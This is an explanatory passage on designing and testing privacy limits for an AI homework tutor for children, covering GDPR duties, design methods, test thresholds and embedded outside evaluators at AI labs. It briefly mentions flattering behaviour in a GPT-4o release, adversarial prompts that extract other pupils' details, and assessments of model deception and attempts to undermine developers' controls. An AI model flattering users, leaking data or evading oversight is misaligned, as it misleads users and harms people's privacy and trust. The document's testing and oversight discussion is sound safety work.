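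Critics reply that Article 17 gives people a right to have data erased, not just hidden. Hu and colleagues argue that methods that change only the prompt or the way the software picks tokens leave the original weights intact, so anyone who has the weights can bypass the change immediately. That includes employees, anyone who steals the weights and, if the company later publishes the model, the public. Filters also have the weaknesses described earlier, including the need to keep a record of what they block, even when someone has asked for that data to be deleted. Critics can add that if developers may always respond to erasure requests with a filter, they have little reason to build systems from which data can be removed.

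The critics are right about open models, because once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't make them keep a filter or recall the copies. For these models, the only dependable protection is to keep private chats out of training or to train with a strong privacy guarantee for each user.

For a closed model, suppression is a reasonable temporary measure if the company also deletes the log, excludes the chat from future training and sets a date for retiring the model. The company could then tell a woman who asked for deletion in June 2026, for example, that a filter now covers her sister's details and that the last model trained on them will be gone by the end of 2027. Without that date, the company could keep using the model indefinitely, and she would have to trust that its filter never fails and its weights never leak.

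## How can designers set these boundaries before release and check that they hold?

A company that trains a model on a child's message may never be able to remove what the model learned from it. Deciding what the model may learn before collecting any messages is much easier than trying to remove it afterwards. Several design methods help a team make that decision, and tests before and after release can show whether the product keeps to it. For example, an AI homework tutor for 13-year-olds might explain exercises, check answers and adapt to each pupil, but pupils will also tell it about things other than schoolwork.

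### Who is responsible for software that keeps learning?

Setting limits in advance makes most sense if designers are responsible for what their software learns later. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that they are. They describe an agent as software that follows a table specifying what to do in each situation. If the software can't change the table, the designers chose every entry and bear full responsibility. A learning agent can rewrite entries, but its designers built the procedure that rewrites them and decided to release the agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that designers keep a strong moral responsibility even for an agent that could rewrite its whole table.

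The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued the opposite in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the maker of a learning machine is much less able to do either once the machine has learned from its surroundings. It would then be unfair to blame the maker, but if nobody is blamed, there is a gap in responsibility.

Matthias is right that designers can't predict particular sentences, but they can often predict kinds of behaviour. Microsoft could not have predicted Tay's exact words, but it could have predicted that strangers would try to make a public bot abusive. The 2017 paper on Tay treated unpredictability as a reason for closer supervision, not as an excuse. The tutor's designers can't know which insults or family secrets pupils will type, but they know pupils will type some, and they can decide that no pupil's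 message will change the model's weights. Matthias's argument is stronger for dangers that even experts did not know about. Before 2025, for example, few developers could have known that a model can pass on a preference to another model through lists of numbers.

### What a team does under each design method

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onwards. It consists of three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats as the product changes. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the product affects and which values are at stake. Pupils use the tutor and teachers set work on it, so both are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders never use the tutor, but it can harm them. They include a mother whose illness a pupil gives as the reason for a late essay, and a classmate whom a pupil accuses of cheating.

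In the empirical investigation, the team talks to these people and watches how they use early versions. It should interview pupils separately from their parents, because a child may want to keep private what a parent wants to see. In the technical investigation, the team examines how features support or harm the values. For example, a memory that stores free text can easily end up holding a diagnosis, which a form with fixed fields would have no place for.

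The European Union's guidance, Ethics by Design, is more specific about when to do each task. Brey and Dainow explain that two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed the approach between 2019 and 2021 with the European Commission's approval. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) defines it as building legal requirements and ethical principles into a system's design, development and monitoring. The Commission's November 2021 guidance derives requirements from six values, including privacy and fairness, and assigns tasks to six phases of development, from setting objectives to testing. In the first phase, the tutor's team would ask whether it needs to train on conversations at all. In the data phase, it would check whether any had been included in the training set by mistake.

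IEEE 7000-2021, an engineering association's standard, sets out a process for turning values into requirements that engineers can build to. The team first describes how people will use the system and in what setting. It then collects the values that stakeholders care about, ranks them, and turns the important ones into "ethical value requirements". Engineers assess the risk that the system will fail each requirement and choose design measures to reduce it. The team keeps records throughout so an outsider can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

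For the tutor, one such chain might run from "privacy" to "a pupil's family problems stay out of school records", then to "the memory has no free-text field", and finally to a line of code that rejects free text. An engineer who later wants to add a notes field can see from this record what the field would put at risk.

These three methods are voluntary, but in Europe data protection by design is a legal duty. Article 25 of the GDPR requires an organisation to build in protective measures when it plans its use of personal data and while it uses the data. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. Under Article 35, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing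 is necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

The tutor would almost certainly need an assessment, because it uses new technology on children, whom European regulators count as vulnerable. Article 35 also requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which here means asking pupils. American law gives a 13-year-old less protection, because the main federal law on children's privacy online covers only children under 13.

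A small company could make the impact assessment its main document, use Friedman's stakeholder analysis to find the people the tutor affects, and trace requirements with the IEEE method, rather than run all four processes in full.

### Settling a conflict between personalisation and privacy

Suppose a pupil tells the tutor that he has dyslexia and that his parents are separating. If the tutor stored this, it could use shorter sentences and make allowances for late work. But the record might reach a teacher who did not know, or a parent in a custody dispute, and it would stay on file even after the boy no longer wanted it there.

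It would be better for the team to test how much personal information the tutor needs than to give each pupil a "remember me" switch, which would leave a hard judgement to a 13-year-old who wants to finish an exercise. Suppose the team tries three versions with similar groups of pupils and gives them the same test a month later. Pupils solve 60 per cent of the problems if their tutor stores nothing, 68 per cent if it stores a list of skills, and 70 per cent if it stores whole conversations. In this invented trial, the list of skills provides four-fifths of the benefit of storing whole conversations, without recording any family history.

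The team therefore chooses the list. The tutor records "adding fractions: needs practice" and "prefers short sentences", but not the dyslexia or the separation. The pupil can see and delete every entry, and the company erases the list at the end of the school year. But the boy may have to explain his late work again, and someone who reads "prefers short sentences" might still guess that he has dyslexia.

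Other conflicts are harder to settle by experiment. If a pupil writes that someone at home is hurting her, deleting the message to protect her privacy could leave her in danger. Passing it on might protect her, but it could also stop other pupils from confiding in the tutor. The developer should work this out with each school, because schools have their own duties and trained staff for such cases. They could agree on which messages go to the staff member responsible for child protection, and the developer could tell pupils about the arrangement before they type anything.

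### What published model rules specify

Some large developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and a company that builds a tutor on such a model starts from those rules. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For example, the assistant may give a public official's office number but not a personal one. The Spec also covers reproduction, and in one example the assistant declines a user's request for the full lyrics of a song.

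Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, relies more on judgement. The version published in January 2026 lists privacy and intellectual property among many values that Claude should weigh against one another. It gives users firmer protection against businesses that build products on Claude, which may not direct Claude to collect users' data illegally. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers dangers such as biological weapons, but not privacy in general or copying.

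Judgement suits personal data reasonably well, since whether a disclosure is proper depends on who receives it. But both documents mainly govern what a model does in a conversation. They don't cover whether the company will train on a pupil's messages, which depends on privacy policies and contracts. They also don't set a failure rate above which the company must withdraw a model. A statement that the assistant protects privacy gives the tutor's team a goal, but the team still has to decide how to test for it and what result is good enough.

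### Four rules for the tutor

The tutor's team might write these four rules:

> 1. We train only on the exercise, whether the pupil's answer was right, which approved hint the tutor gave and how the pupil rated it. We do not train on pupils' messages or photographs.
>
> 2. The tutor stores only skills from the curriculum and reading preferences from a fixed list. We erase both at the end of the school year.
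>
> 3. The tutor repeats a personal detail only to the pupil who typed it, in the same conversation.
>
> 4. Ratings may change which hint the tutor tries first, but they must not train it to accept wrong answers or write pupils' homework.

| Rule | Test | Threshold | Responsible person | Release stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | Send 3,000 invented pupil records through the normal intake, then search the training set | No record found | Head of data | Any record appears, or the search misses a record that testers placed there as a check |
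| 2. Memory | Hold 1,000 conversations that mention health, family or religion, then inspect the memory | No such detail stored | Privacy lead | Any such detail appears |
| 3. Reproduction | Give one account an invented detail and try to obtain it from another, 3,000 times | No leak | Head of testing | Any detail leaks |
| 4. Behaviour | Insist on a wrong answer or demand a finished essay, 2,000 times | At most 10 failures | Head of teaching | Testers count 11 or more failures |

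The first test includes a check that the search works, because a faulty search would find nothing even if the records were there. The invented records work like the canaries described earlier, except that testers look for them in the training data before training starts.

The third test is still needed when the company obeys the first two rules, because a software fault can mix up accounts even if no model is trained on user data. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

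The fourth rule allows some failures because even a good tutor will occasionally misjudge a pupil's answer. Ten failures in 2,000 conversations put the true failure rate below about 0.85 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The third rule allows no failures because a leaked home address is more serious than a bad hint.

Each of these people needs the power to stop the release without the product manager's agreement. Otherwise, the company might let favourable user data outweigh testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Writing down a threshold beforehand makes this harder to do by accident. The company can still change the threshold, but it should have to record who changed it and why.

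### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the tutor leaks a detail in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, the team sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same rule of thumb used earlier for the writing assistant's invented records. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.1 per cent.

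| Independent trials without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tutor could therefore get a perfect score in its third test and still leak in up to 1,000 of a million similar conversations. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. If a million conversations take place each week, the company should run more trials or rely on a design that makes leaks harder, such as separate storage for each pupil.

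The trials must also be independent. If testers write ten questions and make 300 small variations of each, they may have tested only ten ways of asking. Ten trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. Each trial of the third rule should use a new invented pupil, a different way of asking and a new pair of accounts. The team should spread the trials over several days and servers, because a fault that mixes up accounts may appear only when the service is busy.

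Repeating the test until the tutor passes defeats the purpose of testing. A tutor that leaks in 0.1 per cent of conversations passes a 3,000-trial test about 5 per cent of the time. If the team tests it ten times, making only useless changes between tests, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40 per cent. After a failure, the team should find the cause, fix it, and run trials that the engineers have not seen. It should also report how many times it ran the test.

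### Why adversarial users break the assumption

The rule of three applies to conversations like those in the test. A pupil who wants to break the tutor tries one trick after another and improves whatever nearly works, rather than picking questions at random.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes the tutor reveal another pupil's details. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 3 per cent chance of including such a prompt, so the tutor will probably pass. If a pupil later finds one and posts it in a group chat, hundreds of classmates can use it the same evening. The leak rate for ordinary conversations has not changed, but the total number of leaks now depends on how fast the prompt spreads.

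Attackers may also make more attempts than testers did. The researchers who extracted part of a Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1, for example, needed more attempts than the tutor's third test includes.

The team therefore needs a second kind of test, in which people attack the tutor and adapt to its answers. It could pay 20 testers, including some teenagers with their parents' consent, to spend a week trying to obtain invented details. If the testers fail, the team can report how long they tried and which methods they used, but it can't turn that into a percentage. The team can also limit the damage in advance by capping repeated requests, which slows down a search for tricks, and by never giving the model other pupils' details, so that a successful trick reveals little.

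### Checks after release

Checks have to continue after release, because pupils will use the tutor in ways the testers did not imagine and the company will keep changing the model. The company can keep some invented pupils active on the live service, which avoids much of the need for staff to read real conversations and see children's private messages. Every week, testers enter new details through these accounts and try to obtain them from other accounts. An automatic detector can also count answers containing a name or address that does not appear in the current conversation, without showing the text to anyone.

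A button for reporting problems helps, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing leaked. If pupils report one leak in 20, a month without reports is still compatible with about 60 leaks, by the same rule of three. Most pupils wouldn't recognise a classmate's leaked details, and might take them for an invented example.

If a girl reports that the tutor gave her a boy's address, the company should first switch off the feature that caused the leak and preserve only the records it needs to investigate. Under the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and it must tell the boy or his parents if the risk to him is high. It should then find out which rule failed and why its tests missed the failure. If the address came from a photograph of a worksheet and the testers had used only typed messages, the team should add a test that uses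 photographs. The next release must pass the new test as well as the old ones.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

All these checks depend on the company's own staff, who may want the product to succeed. Developers have long let outsiders test models, and OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions before release since GPT-4. The safety research organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests often come too late, when the model is nearly finished, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model itself. The same is true of risks to user data. An outsider who tests only the finished tutor can look for leaks but can't see whether pupils' messages entered the training set.

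In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let assessors work inside their companies, after disagreeing with evaluators over publication rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

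On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) explains that evaluators with the narrowest access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

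A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

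| Assessor | What it may publish | What the company may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own analysis, without Anthropic's approval | Information in set categories |
| Evaluators with the narrowest access at Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic approves | Anything it does not approve |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
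| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR, Transluce and Apollo may also tell the public about restrictions that affected their work. In an early case, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, not just the set categories in its October announcement. Because of this disclosure, readers know that evidence is missing, though they can't check it. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside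 OpenAI's management will see what the public does not.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots but concluded that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

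The announced assessments at OpenAI examine matters such as deception, attempts by models to undermine their developers' controls, and how well monitoring works, but none focuses on personal data. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to this topic, since a model can learn to manipulate people from their ratings. At Anthropic, 春夏冬 reports, METR's access excludes data about customers. This keeps one more group from reading users' chats, but it also prevents METR from checking whether personal details in real chats survive redaction.

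An assessor could check much of this without reading anyone's conversations. It could open ordinary accounts, type invented names and other details into them, and leave training switched on in some and off in others. Later it would search the company's training set for those details. If it found any from accounts with training switched off, the company would have broken its promise. If it found unmasked names from the other accounts, redaction would have failed. The assessor would need only a search tool and the right to publish the counts, which would reveal no trade secrets.

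### Do these methods change products?

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from researchers who developed the methods. In *Informed Consent in the Mozilla Browser* (2002), Friedman, Howe and Felten applied value sensitive design to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They worked out what informed consent requires, including that people understand what they agree to and can refuse, and compared this with how existing browsers treated cookies. They then changed the Mozilla browser so that users could notice and manage cookies as they arrived. The method produced a different design, but the work did not show that a company with a commercial interest in tracking people would have adopted it.

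Impact assessments have led companies to change large commercial products when a powerful customer backed the assessments. In 2018, the Dutch government hired the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft Office. The assessment found that the software was sending Microsoft data about how officials used it, without giving them adequate information or control. Microsoft changed its contract and its software, and a new assessment in 2019 found that these changes had dealt with the high risks in the desktop version. In 2021, Google agreed to change its terms for Dutch schools after an assessment found high risks in its education software and the regulator warned schools about using it.

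In these cases, the assessors did not work for the company that made the product, and the customer could have stopped using it. A developer assessing its tutor would face less pressure, unless schools refused to buy the tutor without an assessment. Regulators can also act when an assessment is poor. In July 2022, Denmark's regulator banned schools in Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software, partly because the municipality had not assessed the risks properly.

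Written principles alone may have very little effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas, and told some of them to consider a professional code of ethics, which made no observable difference to their decisions. The experiment tested a code rather than a full design method, and responses to hypothetical dilemmas may not reflect behaviour at work, but the result suggests that the tutor's team should spend more time on tests than on a statement of values.

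Others criticise the design methods as hard to use. Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, reviewed dozens of proposals and found many too abstract to turn easily into concrete designs. Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022) argued that none of the notable approaches was yet both rigorous and practical, and that they did not fit current software development. A team that updates its model every week can't repeat a six-month study of values each time, but it can rerun the tests for its four rules and reopen the design questions only when it wants to change a rule or add a feature.

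In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the law professor Ari Waldman argues that companies can produce policies, assessments and audits that look like compliance while leaving their products much as they were. The GDPR doesn't generally require a company to publish its impact assessment, so outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. Signs of mere paperwork are that the company finished the assessment after building the product, or that nobody can name a feature the assessment changed. The tutor's team could point to the free-text memory it decided not to build.

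Even a careful process may leave the main decisions to the developer. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits (2011) objected that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory for choosing between conflicting values. Under IEEE 7000, teams rank values, but the company still chooses whom to consult and approves the ranking. A team that wants to collect more data can interview enthusiastic teachers and rank personalisation first.

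A defender could reply that no theory would settle such conflicts to everyone's satisfaction, and that people can at least challenge a recorded choice. This argument holds only if someone outside the company can see the record and act on it. The tutor's developer could publish its impact assessment and test results, and let a panel of pupils, parents and teachers veto any proposal for the tutor to store more. The panel would need its own adviser, because few parents can judge whether 3,000 trials are enough.
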